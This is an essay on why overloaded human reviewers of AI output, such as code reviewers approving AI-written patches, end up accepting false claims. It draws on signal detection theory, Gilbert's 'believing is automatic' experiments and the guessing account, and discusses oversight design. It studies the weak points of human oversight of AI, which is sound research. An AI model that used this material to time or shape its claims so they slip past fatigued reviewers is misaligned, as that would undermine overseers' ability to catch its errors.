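# Why overloaded human overseers believe AI claims, and what oversight design should do about it

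## What a reviewer of AI claims does, and two ways overload can spoil it

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor AI systems, check their output and overrule them when necessary. Examples include a doctor reading an AI system's diagnosis and a programmer inspecting AI-written code. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). In most oversight work, a person (the *reviewer*) has to decide what to do about a *claim*, which is anything an AI system puts forward as true or correctly done, such as an answer, a patch to a program or a report that a task is finished. AI systems now produce claims faster than people can check them, and a reviewer who is short of time, attention or energy may let through some that she should have stopped.

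Programmers feel this acutely. At most software companies, a colleague has to read and approve a patch before it enters the shared code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 others about how AI-written patches had changed this work. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. About 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

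### Accepting, rejecting and approving

One such developer might have nine AI-written patches to review and her own work waiting. She traces the logic of one patch, finds it sound and from then on treats it as working code, which is *acceptance*. Another patch deletes a security check, so she sends it back, which is *rejection*. A third passes its tests, but she cannot tell what it will do to old customer accounts. She understands what the patch is supposed to do but neither accepts nor rejects it, which is *suspension of judgement*.

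A reviewer can err by accepting an AI claim that is wrong (*overreliance*) or by rejecting or ignoring one that is right (*underreliance*). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses much the same definitions. In an interview with Newman and colleagues, one developer described a case of overreliance in which an AI-written patch fixed the fault in question but broke something else in how people viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the patch had gone in. Underreliance leaves less evidence, because when a reviewer sends a sound patch back to its author, somebody loses a day but nobody files a bug report.

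A reviewer can approve a claim without believing it, and the difference matters a good deal for reading the evidence. Approving takes only a click, while belief shows in what the reviewer does afterwards, such as whether she builds on the patch next week without checking it again. A developer who approves a patch to please an impatient colleague, then watches the error logs all evening, has approved it without believing it works. Newman and colleagues often heard of this. One developer said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests, which are patches submitted for review), and another said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar habit among people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and keep stopping to ask for permission. After enough of these prompts, users stop attending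 to what they are permitting.

A reviewer can also refuse an AI claim while still undecided about whether it is true. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they handle patches written by people and by AI. About 44% said they would block approval of an AI-written patch while doubts remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers describe policy, and someone who sincerely holds this policy may still approve patches without resolving their doubts at the end of the workday. Neither survey measured how many bad patches reviewers approved.

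Some claims would be too hard for the developer to assess even with nothing else to do. *Scalable oversight* means methods for letting people supervise AI work that they could not judge well unaided, for example by having a second AI system criticise the first one's answer. A person often still has to accept or reject the result, so overload can undermine these methods too.

### Load, time pressure and fatigue

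"Overload" runs together several conditions that experimenters produce in quite different ways.

*Cognitive load* is the demand that other things place on a person's attention and working memory while they are making a judgement. Researchers usually impose it by adding a second task. According to *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, people may be asked to memorise a string of letters and digits, hold a pattern of dots in mind or classify musical tones. A second task can also measure load, on the principle that people respond to it more slowly when the main task demands more attention. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people responded to signals on their skin while trying to understand code. They responded about 11% more slowly when they had an AI assistant to consult, even after the researchers excluded trials in which typing interfered with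 their responses. An assistant can therefore add to its user's cognitive load.

*Time pressure* is a limit on the time available for a judgement. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had people judge whether news headlines were true. Half of them had six seconds per headline and lost the bonus for that item if they took longer. The limit was mild, since the median answer in a pilot without a deadline had taken 6.9 seconds.

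*Fatigue* is a decline in performance or effort after long work. Experimenters mostly induce it by having people work on a task for a long time. *A New Method for Inducing Mental Fatigue* lists the common tasks, including the Stroop task (name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour) and the n-back task (say whether the current item matches the one a set number of steps earlier). Load ends when the second job ends, but fatigue lasts for a while after the work stops. The two can overlap, because short tasks can also cause fatigue if they are demanding and poorly rewarded (*A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*).

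Researchers do not always keep these conditions apart. Sultan and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with headlines imposed a seven-second deadline and a memory task together, so there is no way to tell which one impaired people's judgment. The conditions are even harder to separate at work. The developer with nine patches is thinking about her own unfinished work while a colleague asks for approval, and she has already been reading for six hours.

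### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose she now lets more bad patches through than she did in the morning. She may no longer see what is wrong with them, or she may see as well as ever but now want more proof before she objects. Signal detection theory, a framework from research on the senses, separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task.

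The idea is that every claim gives the reviewer some evidence that it is false, such as an odd variable name or a test that seems too easy. False claims give more on average, but some true claims look suspicious and some false ones look sound. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects any claim whose evidence of falsehood exceeds it. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average amounts of such evidence for false and true claims, in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means she needs more evidence of falsehood before she rejects a claim.

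Both quantities come from two rates. Let H be the share of false claims that she rejects and F the share of true claims that she rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28. The formulas assume that both groups form bell curves of equal width. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts the rejection of an error as a hit, as this report does. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the acceptance of correct advice, which reverses the sign of c.

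Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. When rested, she rejects 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her criterion is −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

If overload lowers the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) to 1.2 but leaves her criterion (c) at 0.22, then z(H) = d′/2 − c = 0.38 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −0.82. She now rejects about 65% of the false claims and 21% of the true ones. If overload instead leaves her sensitivity at 2.12 and raises her criterion to 0.82, she rejects about 59% of the false claims and 3% of the true ones.

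| | Rested | Sensitivity falls | Criterion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.12 | 1.20 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| False claims let through (of 100) | 20 | 35 | 41 |
| True claims rejected (of 900) | 90 | about 185 | 27 |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 890 | about 780 | about 932 |

More false claims get through in both cases. But the developer whose sensitivity fell also sends back twice as many good patches as before, and she approves fewer patches in total, about 750, down from about 830. "Confused" describes her better than "gullible". Only the developer whose criterion rose has become more believing, in the sense that the same evidence of a fault no longer leads her to object. However, the formulas use only her responses, so if those are clicks on an approve button, a rise in c may reflect either belief or mere compliance.

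The bottom row of the table shows a problem with grading reviewers by accuracy. When the criterion rises, the share of right decisions goes up from 89% to 93%, even though the number of missed errors doubles. This happens because most claims are true, so accepting them is usually correct. The change prevents 63 wrongful rejections but adds 21 missed errors, so it does net harm only if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. A missed typo on a help page may not be that harmful, but missing the deleted security check surely is.

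Chen and colleagues found accuracy misleading in a real data set, though their overseers were AI models. As the account of the work accompanying each recommendation grew more elaborate, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models had become more suspicious and were rejecting correct work, but their sensitivity had not dropped. The researchers observe that the two faults call for opposite remedies, a more capable overseer for poor sensitivity and a recalibrated one for a misplaced criterion.

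To tell the two faults apart in people, one has to look at how they judge true claims. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that when people detect fewer targets, false alarms (here, rejections of true claims) rise if sensitivity has fallen, and fall if the observer has become more reluctant to respond. A company that counts only missed bugs cannot tell which has happened. Nor can an experimenter whose rested subjects hardly ever reject a true claim, because their false-alarm rate is already too low to fall much.

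Both patterns appeared in one experiment on a job much like the developer's. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) asked 80 students whether each of 200 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Only 15 pairs showed different people. The students had lower sensitivity with two or four seconds per pair than with ten, and their criterion did not reliably change. Sultan and colleagues got the same result with their headlines. Over the course of the face-matching session, however, sensitivity stayed steady and the criterion moved towards "same person". The students caught 74% of the mismatches in the first block and 53% in the last, while their accuracy on true matches rose from 66% to 81%. Fatigue may explain that shift, but so may learning, since the experimenters had told the students that mismatches would be rarer, and each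 block contained only three of them.

Rubber-stamping can look like a loss of sensitivity combined with a shift in criterion. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of research on people who watch for rare signals, much of it a dispute over whether long watches dull sensitivity or shift the criterion. They warn that an observer who stops attending for a while is hard to distinguish from one who has suffered both changes. Suppose the rested developer checks half of her claims with full care and approves the other half unread. She then rejects 40% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The formulas give d′ = 1.39 and c = 0.95, a loss of sensitivity and a large shift towards acceptance, although she judges the claims she reads exactly as before.

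People do not always lean towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues pooled ten data sets in which people received AI advice on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. People took correct advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time, and turned down wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates show poor sensitivity and a criterion set towards rejection. But these people had their own answers to defend, whereas a developer who opens an unfamiliar patch generally has none.

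### Three explanations

Three accounts could explain why an overloaded reviewer might become readier to accept claims. On the Spinozan model, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and overload prevents the later, effortful step of rejecting it. On the guessing account, overload leaves her unsure, and unsure people guess "true". On the effort account, she accepts because the effort this saves seems to outweigh the value of checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models unbiased workers who check less for that reason.

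A rise in the criterion is compatible with all of these explanations, so measuring c will not show which is right, and a designer who picks the wrong one may well choose the wrong remedy. If understanding a claim already brings acceptance, the developer needs attention to spare after she has read the patch, and a shorter queue would help her more than a general warning to be sceptical. If she is guessing, the tool could offer her a "cannot tell" button or show her how often this particular system gets such patches wrong. If she has worked out that checking is not worth the effort, a compulsory ten-second pause will probably only make her wait, and the company should instead make checking easier or count review as part of her job.

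## The view that understanding a claim already means accepting it

Suppose an AI coding tool attaches a note to one of the developer's nine patches: "This change leaves the login check in place." Most people would say that she only understands the note when she reads it, and that she believes or disbelieves it after looking at the code. This is the Cartesian model, named after René Descartes, who described the mind this way in the seventeenth century. On this model, accepting and rejecting a claim are two possible results of a single assessment, which comes after understanding. On the Spinozan model, she believes the note as soon as she understands it, and can reject it only afterwards.

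The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found a way to test the two models against each other. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, argue that Spinoza's account is less odd than it sounds, because people readily accept a similar account of eyesight. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves before reasoning about whether the dog is real. People who know that the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer and have to correct the impression. If the ability to understand speech grew out of the ability to perceive, people may initially believe what they hear much as they believe what they see. Spinoza's thesis requires only that a person believe for an instant what she understands, so her feeling that she can consider an idea neutrally is weak evidence against it.

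### A library that labels only its fiction

Gilbert and colleagues explain the difference with a library of a few million books, only a small number of which are fiction. The librarians could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, so any book without a tag would be recognizable as unread. Or they could tag only the novels, which would take far less work, but a new novel that nobody has read yet would look exactly like non-fiction.

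On the Spinozan model, the mind works like the library with one kind of tag. It marks only the claims a person has found false, so a claim she has merely understood looks the same in memory as one she has checked and found true. This saves effort as long as most claims are true. It would serve a reviewer fairly well if her AI system were right nine times in ten, and badly if the system were right half the time.

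Given enough time, both libraries sort every book correctly, so a visitor cannot tell them apart by asking about famous titles. The visitor would have to add *The War of the Worlds* to the shelves, keep the librarian from reading it and then ask what it is. A librarian who tags fiction and non-fiction in different colours will answer that she does not know yet, while one who tags only fiction will answer that it is non-fiction.

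The same test works for any two-stage process, because a process that runs short of time or attention yields whatever its first stage has produced. This is the principle of premature output. On the Cartesian model, the first stage produces a claim that is understood but not yet judged, so an overloaded reviewer should be undecided. On the Spinozan model, it produces an accepted claim, so she would wrongly accept false claims but still correctly accept true ones, which need no second step.

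### Interrupting people who have just read "false"

The first experiment by Gilbert and colleagues followed this plan. Thirty-five women studying at the University of Texas believed they were learning words of the Native American language Hopi. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The experimenters had invented the words, so nobody could check a sentence against what she already knew. After a blank screen, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds. On four of the twelve trials that counted, a tone sounded 750 milliseconds after that word appeared, and the participant had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end, she answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by pressing a button for true, false, no information or never seen.

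| | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentence, no tone | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True sentence, tone | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False sentence, no tone | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False sentence, tone | 33% | 35% | 32% |

(The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.) The tone made almost no difference to memory for true sentences, but it cut correct answers about false ones from 55% to 35%. The Spinozan model implies this asymmetry, and the Cartesian model gives no reason to expect it. The last column still gives the Cartesian model some support, because 8 of the 20 percentage points lost on false sentences went to undecided answers, while the other 12 went to "true".

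The result also helps show how a Spinozan reviewer would look in signal detection terms. If load stops her from rejecting some false claims but does not affect how she handles true ones, H falls and F stays the same. Suppose the rested developer, who rejected 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, now rejects 60% and 10%. Her d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.53 and her c rises from 0.22 to 0.51. So the Spinozan model does not imply a pure shift in criterion, and a fall in measured sensitivity is not evidence against it.

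The evidence is thin, though. Gilbert and colleagues dropped two participants who had missed tones, and each of the remaining 33 had only two interrupted false sentences. That makes 66 answers, so a difference of 20 percentage points is about 13 answers. For correct answers, the interaction between the tone and the truth of the sentence was statistically significant (p = .028), but the rise in false sentences remembered as true, the error central to the model, narrowly missed significance (p = .067).

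Gilbert and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants were guessing, and their data count against it. If the tone had made participants forget some false sentences and then guess "true", they should have mistaken old sentences for new ones more often with the tone, but the rates were similar (9% with it and 8% without). When they wrongly claimed to recognise a sentence they had never seen, they also called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). If they had instead remembered a sentence but guessed "true" because they were unsure of its label, they should have hesitated. But they were faster to call a false sentence true when it had been interrupted (3.4 seconds) than when it had not (4.0 seconds).

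The first reply is good because it deals directly with forgotten sentences. The second assumes that speed measures confidence, but a person who has no idea may also guess quickly to get the question over with. Other researchers have since reanalysed the design and failed to repeat the result under different conditions, mostly while investigating whether guessing explained it.

The Hopi task also differs from a reviewer's work because the computer told participants which sentences were false, and they only had to remember. The developer has to find out for herself that the note about the login check is wrong. Her position would be closer to theirs if a colleague told her the note was wrong while she was answering a message, and a week later she built on the patch as though the note had been right.

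### Warning people beforehand, and asking them merely to read

On the Spinozan model, people cannot drop the default of "true", even when they expect falsehoods. If the default were only a sensible habit, someone listening to propaganda could start from "false" and mark the few exceptions as true, and an interruption would then make her mistake truths for falsehoods.

Gilbert and colleagues showed 20 women short videos of 16 smiling men. Each man was supposedly either happy or hiding sadness, and the word "true" or "false" told the viewer which. The word sometimes came after the face and sometimes before it, which let her know in advance whether the smile would be sincere. On some trials she also had to report whether a tone was high or low. This extra task hardly affected memory for sincere smiles (60% correct without it, 65% with it), but it cut correct answers about insincere ones from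 65% to 35%. Whether the word came before or after the face made no detectable difference.

If the advance warning really did fail, that would matter a great deal for oversight, because a general warning that an AI system makes mistakes is weaker than a warning that a particular claim is false. But only 18 women remained in the analysis, and each saw only one insincere smile with both an advance warning and a tone. An experiment this small could easily miss a real benefit from the warning.

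The figures also fit an explanation other than the Spinozan model. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so if they called 35% of the insincere smiles false after a tone, they called about 65% of them true, the same share as for the sincere smiles. Their d′ was therefore about zero, meaning that they could no longer tell the two groups apart, and they leaned towards "true" for both. That fits the Spinozan model, in which people first take every smile to be sincere and the tone prevents any correction. It fits equally well if people remember nothing about a man's sincerity and guess that he meant his smile. Gilbert and colleagues did check whether the smiles looked convincing. Two judges who did not know which smiles were sincere gave them an average of 4.9 on a scale from 1 (very insincere) to 9 (very sincere).

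The third experiment had no interruptions. Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They then saw a series of true and false statements. Before each one, the computer displayed an instruction either to judge whether the statement was true or only to read it as fast as possible. A fake eye-tracking machine encouraged students to follow the speed-reading instruction. Some of the statements that students had only read reappeared about ten seconds later, and this time the students had to judge whether they were true.

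Students were more likely to call a statement true if they had already read it quickly. Correct answers about true statements rose from 91.6% to 95.9%, and correct answers about false ones fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. Students who had judged a false statement the first time judged it more accurately the second time. So reading false statements without judging them made students less accurate, even though they had learned the facts minutes before and had nothing else to do. A reviewer does something similar when she skims an AI system's summary of a patch before she opens the code.

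Familiarity is another possible explanation, since people tend to rate statements they have met before as truer. Gilbert and colleagues reply that mere repetition cannot be the cause, because repetition helped when students had judged the statement the first time. This does not settle the question, because a student who has already answered "no" can remember her answer, and that memory may outweigh the feeling of familiarity even if the feeling is just as strong.

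### Prison terms for labelled falsehoods

All three experiments asked people directly whether something was true. A better test would be whether people act on claims they know to be false. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) ran such a test in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, using false information about criminal defendants.

Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports on a screen. They knew that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The red statements made the crime look worse in one report and milder in the other. Half of the participants also had to search for a digit while the red statements were on the screen. Everyone then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years.

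A reader who disregarded the red statements would have no reason to let them affect the prison sentence. In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay on the experiment, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that participants without the digit task recommended 7.03 years when the false details were damning and 6.03 when they were excusing. Those with the digit task recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years, so the task widened the gap from one year to more than five. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, calculate an effect size of f = .68 for this difference, where .40 conventionally counts as large.

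This is better evidence than the Hopi experiment because participants did not have to label anything before choosing prison terms, so a habit of answering "true" to questions cannot explain the terms they chose. It does not show how the false details influenced them. Participants may have believed each red statement as they read it and had no attention left to reject it, or they may have been too busy looking for a digit to notice the colour.

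The participants also took a memory test. Those with the digit task misremembered more false statements as true, but their memory for true statements was no worse than anyone else's. This asymmetry resembles the one in the Hopi experiment. Pantazi and colleagues point out that the digits appeared only during the false statements, so memory for the true ones may have been unaffected only because nothing disturbed the reader. When they ran their own version with the distraction spread over both kinds of statement, the false details swayed undistracted listeners about as much as distracted ones.

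Expertise does not seem to protect people from being influenced by such details. In *Is justice blind or myopic?*, Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020) played similar reports to students acting as jurors and to professional judges, with one speaker reading the true evidence and another reading the false. Both groups knew which speaker to disregard, but the false evidence still influenced their decisions.

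The third experiment of 1993 used time pressure in place of a second task. Participants read false information about a college student and then rated how much they liked the student. The false information affected the ratings of those who had to hurry. On the Spinozan model, a deadline and a distraction should have the same effect because each cuts off the second stage. The headline and face-matching experiments by Sultan and colleagues and by Fysh and Bindemann fit the model less well, since time pressure lowered sensitivity without reliably shifting the criterion. However, nobody told participants in those experiments which items were false, and they may have run out of time to find out.

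### Mandelbaum's argument that thinking is believing

Gilbert's team concluded that the mind will "err on the side of belief more often than doubt". The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum goes further. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, writes that "we cannot withhold assent from any proposition we happen to consider", whether it comes from someone else or from one's own imagination. The argument runs roughly as follows:

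1. If people first understand a claim neutrally and then accept or reject it by one and the same process, load should hinder accepting as much as rejecting.
2. Load hinders rejecting and does not hinder accepting.
3. So accepting and rejecting are different processes, and only rejecting takes effort.
4. People accept claims even when they know in advance that the claims are false, so accepting is not under their control.
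5. The best explanation of an effortless and uncontrolled process is a reflex, which having the thought is enough to set off.
6. So people believe every claim that they entertain, and they can reject it only afterwards.

For the second premise, Mandelbaum relies on the Hopi experiment and on studies of personality questionnaires. Some people tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, and in one study these people responded faster than everyone else. In another, participants who had to pick out piano notes from background music while answering said "yes" more often than those who heard the same music but could ignore it. If agreeing took as much mental work as disagreeing, we would not expect the extra task to increase "yes" answers.

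The fourth premise rests on a different kind of experiment, in which participants read 25 pairs of suicide notes, tried to pick out the real one in each pair, and then received scores that the experimenters had made up. Even after the experimenters admitted this, people with high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and people with low scores thought they were worse. Other researchers repeated the experiment and announced before it began that the scores would be fake, but the scores still influenced participants. This counts against the explanation that beliefs are simply hard to dislodge once formed. Mandelbaum infers that participants believed the scores as they read them, even though they knew the scores were fake.

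Mandelbaum uses "belief" to mean a state that comes in degrees, serves as a starting point for inference and combines with desires to produce behaviour. On this theory, entertaining a claim raises a person's confidence in it to roughly the level at which it could affect what she does. She need not notice this or agree to it. Mandelbaum distinguishes accepting a claim, which happens automatically and often unconsciously, from endorsing it, which a person does deliberately. If the developer sincerely told a colleague that she had formed no view about the login note, she would be mistaken on this theory.

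A critic can accept the first three steps and still doubt the conclusion. The Cartesian model, as Mandelbaum defines it, combines two ideas: that people can understand a claim without believing it, and that accepting and rejecting a claim take equal effort. The experiments count against the second idea. But if understanding is neutral and storing the verdict "false" merely takes more work than storing "true", load would produce the errors Gilbert found without anyone believing a claim just by understanding it. The view that thinking is believing concerns the first instant of understanding, and the experiments cannot show whether the mind was neutral or convinced at that point because they measure what people remember or decide some time later.

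Mandelbaum's fourth premise is meant to close this gap, since a neutral reader who knew the scores were bogus should have been able to ignore them. But she may have started out neutral and then failed to keep the warning in mind when she rated herself. Someone who reads "correct" 24 times may also come up with reasons why she is good at the task, and those reasons remain even if she discounts the score.

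Another difficulty is what "belief" means. To decide whether a patch is safe, the developer has to consider both that it is safe and that it is not. Mandelbaum accepts that people therefore hold many contradictory beliefs. But if each of these thoughts is strong enough to affect behaviour, we would expect people to act on passing thoughts far more often than they seem to. If most are too weak or brief for that, "believing" a claim in the first instant means little more than having it in mind, and the Cartesian could agree. The theory is most interesting between these extremes, where an idea that a person never endorsed still influences a later decision, as the red statements influenced the prison terms. Mandelbaum presents the theory only as plausible enough to deserve further investigation.

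Oversight designers can leave much of this dispute open. A reviewer who believes a false note for half a second and then corrects herself does no harm. The harm comes when something interrupts her and she carries the note into her later work, which can also happen on the critic's version. The two versions differ over the remedy. If the problem is storing the verdict "false", giving her a better verdict to store might help.

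### Telling children what is true instead

In a study presented in 2026, researchers adapted the Hopi experiment for 117 children aged three to eight. The children watched a novice and an expert learning about a new kind of animal, the modi. The novice made 12 statements, such as "Modis are friendly". The expert confirmed half of them ("Yes, that's right!") and denied the other half ("No, that's wrong!"). The children then answered yes-or-no questions about the modis. Two months later they answered the same questions again and took a test of executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and hold back impulses.

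Children with weaker executive function remembered the denied statements less accurately, even after the researchers allowed for age. Executive function made no such difference for the confirmed statements. Denied statements also made up 56% of those that the children got right at first but wrong two months later. These results fit the view that rejecting a claim takes controlled effort and accepting it does not. They would also appear if children with weaker self-control simply say "yes" more often when an adult asks them something.

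To separate these explanations, the researchers began a second study with two changes. The children chose between two descriptions, such as prickly fur and smooth fur, so a habit of saying "yes" could not affect the answer. And for half of them, the expert stated something incompatible with the novice's claim, such as "Modis are mean", instead of saying that the novice was wrong. In preliminary data from 111 children, those with weaker executive function still had trouble when the expert had only said "No, that's wrong!", but not when the expert had stated what was true.

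A habit of saying "yes" therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in children. The other results fit Gilbert's account and the critic's about equally well. On the Spinozan model, the child accepts the new claim "Modis are mean" without effort, and it replaces the old one. On the critic's version, she no longer has to remember a bare "wrong" and connect it to the right sentence. Either way, a colleague would help the developer more by telling her "the login check now runs only for new accounts" than by saying "that note is wrong", and designers of review tools could word corrections the same way. The researchers planned to test 181 children in the second study and had tested 111 when they reported these results, so the difference between the two kinds of correction may still shrink or grow.

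## The view that uncertain people guess a claim is true

Suppose a colleague asks the developer whether the coding tool's note about the login check was right. She read the note last week while answering a message, and she cannot remember what she found in the code. If she has to say yes or no, she will probably say yes, because most of the tool's notes are right. Anyone who recorded only her answer would conclude that she believed the note, although she has no opinion about it.

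Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, argue that guessing explains Gilbert's results. Their *informed Cartesian account* keeps the Cartesian idea that load leaves people undecided, and adds that people who have to answer anyway guess from context, using what they know about how often claims of that kind are true. People mostly tell the truth, so the guess is usually "true" and usually right. In other contexts the guess should change. Police officers, for example, tend to judge suspects' statements as lies, which Street and Kingstone attribute to a belief that suspects generally lie. On the Spinozan model, an officer would initially believe a suspect's statement, as anyone would, and would need effort to stop believing it.

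It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from a reviewer's decisions alone. When rested, the developer rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Suppose load leaves her undecided about a quarter of all claims, and she approves these because most claims are true. She now rejects 60% of false claims and 7.5% of true ones. The Spinozan reviewer in the earlier example also rejected 60% of false claims, but still rejected 10% of true ones. That is a difference of 22 or 23 rejections among 900 sound patches. Even this difference disappears if the guesser calls one in ten of the undecided claims false, to match the tool's record, because she then rejects 10% of true claims too. Experimenters have therefore looked for situations in which a guesser and a believer would behave differently.

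### Letting people answer "unsure"

People who are guessing can stop if they are allowed to say they don't know, but people who believe a claim have no reason to change their answer. Street and Kingstone recruited 82 students for a version of Gilbert's tone task. The students watched 20 silent eight-second clips of people describing someone they had supposedly met on holiday. After each clip, the word "Lie" or "Truth" appeared, and in eight of the trials a tone interrupted the students just after the word, as in the Hopi experiment. Later they saw photographs of the speakers and tried to recall which word had followed each speaker's clip. About half could answer only "lie" or "truth", and the rest could also answer "unsure".

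With two options, students answered "truth" for 56% of the speakers when there had been a tone and 47% when there had not. With three options, the tone made no reliable difference. After Street and Kingstone excluded the "unsure" answers, the shares were 48% with the tone and 51% without it. They calculated that the data from the three-option group favoured no effect of the tone over some effect by about 11 to 1.

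Only 10% of the answers were "unsure", which may be too few to remove a truth bias. If 56 in 100 answers would otherwise have been "truth", an even split would require 12 "unsure" answers, assuming every one of them replaced a "truth" answer. If only four in five guesses would have been "truth", it would require 20. Half of the clips came with a tone, so the rate of "unsure" answers after a tone could have been as high as 20%. The guessing account can therefore explain the result, but only if students rarely answered "unsure" without a tone or nearly all their guesses would have been "truth". Street and Kingstone did find that the extra option reduced "truth" answers and not "lie" answers.

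It is less clear how informed these guesses were. Half of the speakers had been labeled "Lie", so students who based their guesses on the experiment would have guessed "truth" only half the time. The account works only if students ignored what they had just seen and relied on everyday experience.

A defender of the Spinozan model can also accept the figures but interpret them differently. Suppose the tone leaves a student with a weak belief that a speaker was honest, so she presses "truth" if there are two buttons and "unsure" if there are three. Discarding the "unsure" answers would then discard the beliefs that the tone had produced. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert's evidence also consists of explicit answers, and that Gilbert's team used load to expose automatic belief. If answers under load reveal such belief when people have two options, they should also do so when people have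 three. This is a fair reply to a general appeal to hidden beliefs, but it does not rule out beliefs too weak to make a student press "truth" when she can press "unsure".

Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, object that critics usually compare Gilbert's results with experiments that imposed no load, although load is what should make rejecting a claim harder than accepting it. Street and Kingstone imposed a load, so the objection does not apply to them. Porot and Mandelbaum also cite a study, then under review, that measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, which changes with slight sweating. People who misremembered a false sentence as true showed a different response from people who misremembered a true one as false. We would expect the same response if both errors were guesses. This would be useful evidence if it holds up, but a bodily difference between two errors does not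 by itself show that one of them involves belief.

In *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) studied the first moments of a judgement. Participants had to start answering as soon as a speaker appeared, and change their answer whenever they changed their mind. When they could choose only between lie and truth, their early answers favoured truth, as the Spinozan model predicts. This bias disappeared when they could also indicate that they were undecided. The result is harder to reconcile with the Spinozan model than the tone experiment is because, according to the model, automatic belief occurs in these first moments.

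But uncertain people do not always guess "true". *Are You Hiding Something From Me?* (Street and Richardson, 2014) reports an earlier experiment in which 79 students, with no second task, watched each speaker to the end, usually for about half a minute, before answering. Adding an "unsure" option barely changed the share of "truth" answers (54% without it, 50% with it), but it cut "lie" answers from 46% to 33%. Students who had doubts had apparently been answering "lie" when they could not say "unsure". They may have taken their own uncertainty as a sign of deceit, or they may have suspected a lie but chosen "unsure" to avoid accusing anyone.

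Street and Richardson suggest that people rely on the assumption that most people tell the truth early on, when they have little else to go by. A developer who has glanced at a patch may therefore lean towards approving it, while one who has read it all and still feels uneasy may lean towards rejecting it. An "unsure" button in a review tool could then replace some rejections as well as some approvals.

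### Telling a memory from a guess

Someone who correctly answers "true" may remember the label or may have guessed. *Multinomial processing tree models* estimate how often each happens. The researcher draws a tree of the steps that could lead to each answer and assigns a probability to every step. A computer then finds the probabilities that best reproduce how often people gave each answer.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, applied such a model to an experiment with 208 people. Participants read 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam supposedly made without additives. A green badge marked the claims that a consumer institute had supposedly found true, and a red badge marked the false ones. Twelve claims had no badge because nobody had checked them. One group saw 36 green badges and 12 red ones, and the other group saw the reverse.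 Everyone then looked at the 60 old claims mixed with 30 new ones and said which were old and what badge each old claim had carried.

Consider a participant in the mostly-true group who has read a claim with a red badge. The model estimates that she recognises the claim with probability 0.64. If she does, she remembers the red badge with probability 0.66 and has forgotten it with probability 0.34. If she has forgotten it, she guesses that there was some badge with probability 0.57, and that it was green with probability 0.66. The probability that she wrongly answers "true" in this way is

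0.64 × 0.34 × 0.57 × 0.66 ≈ 0.08

She may also fail to recognise the claim (0.36), guess that it is old (0.25), guess that it had a badge (0.76) and guess that the badge was green (0.73):

0.36 × 0.25 × 0.76 × 0.73 ≈ 0.05

Together, these paths lead her to call about 13% of the false claims true. The same arithmetic gives the other error rates in the table.

| | Mostly true claims | Mostly false claims |
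|---|---|---|
| Remembers a green badge | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Remembers a red badge | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Remembers that there was no badge | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Guesses green rather than red, for a claim she recognises | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| False claims called true | 13% | 7% |
| True claims called false | 6% | 19% |

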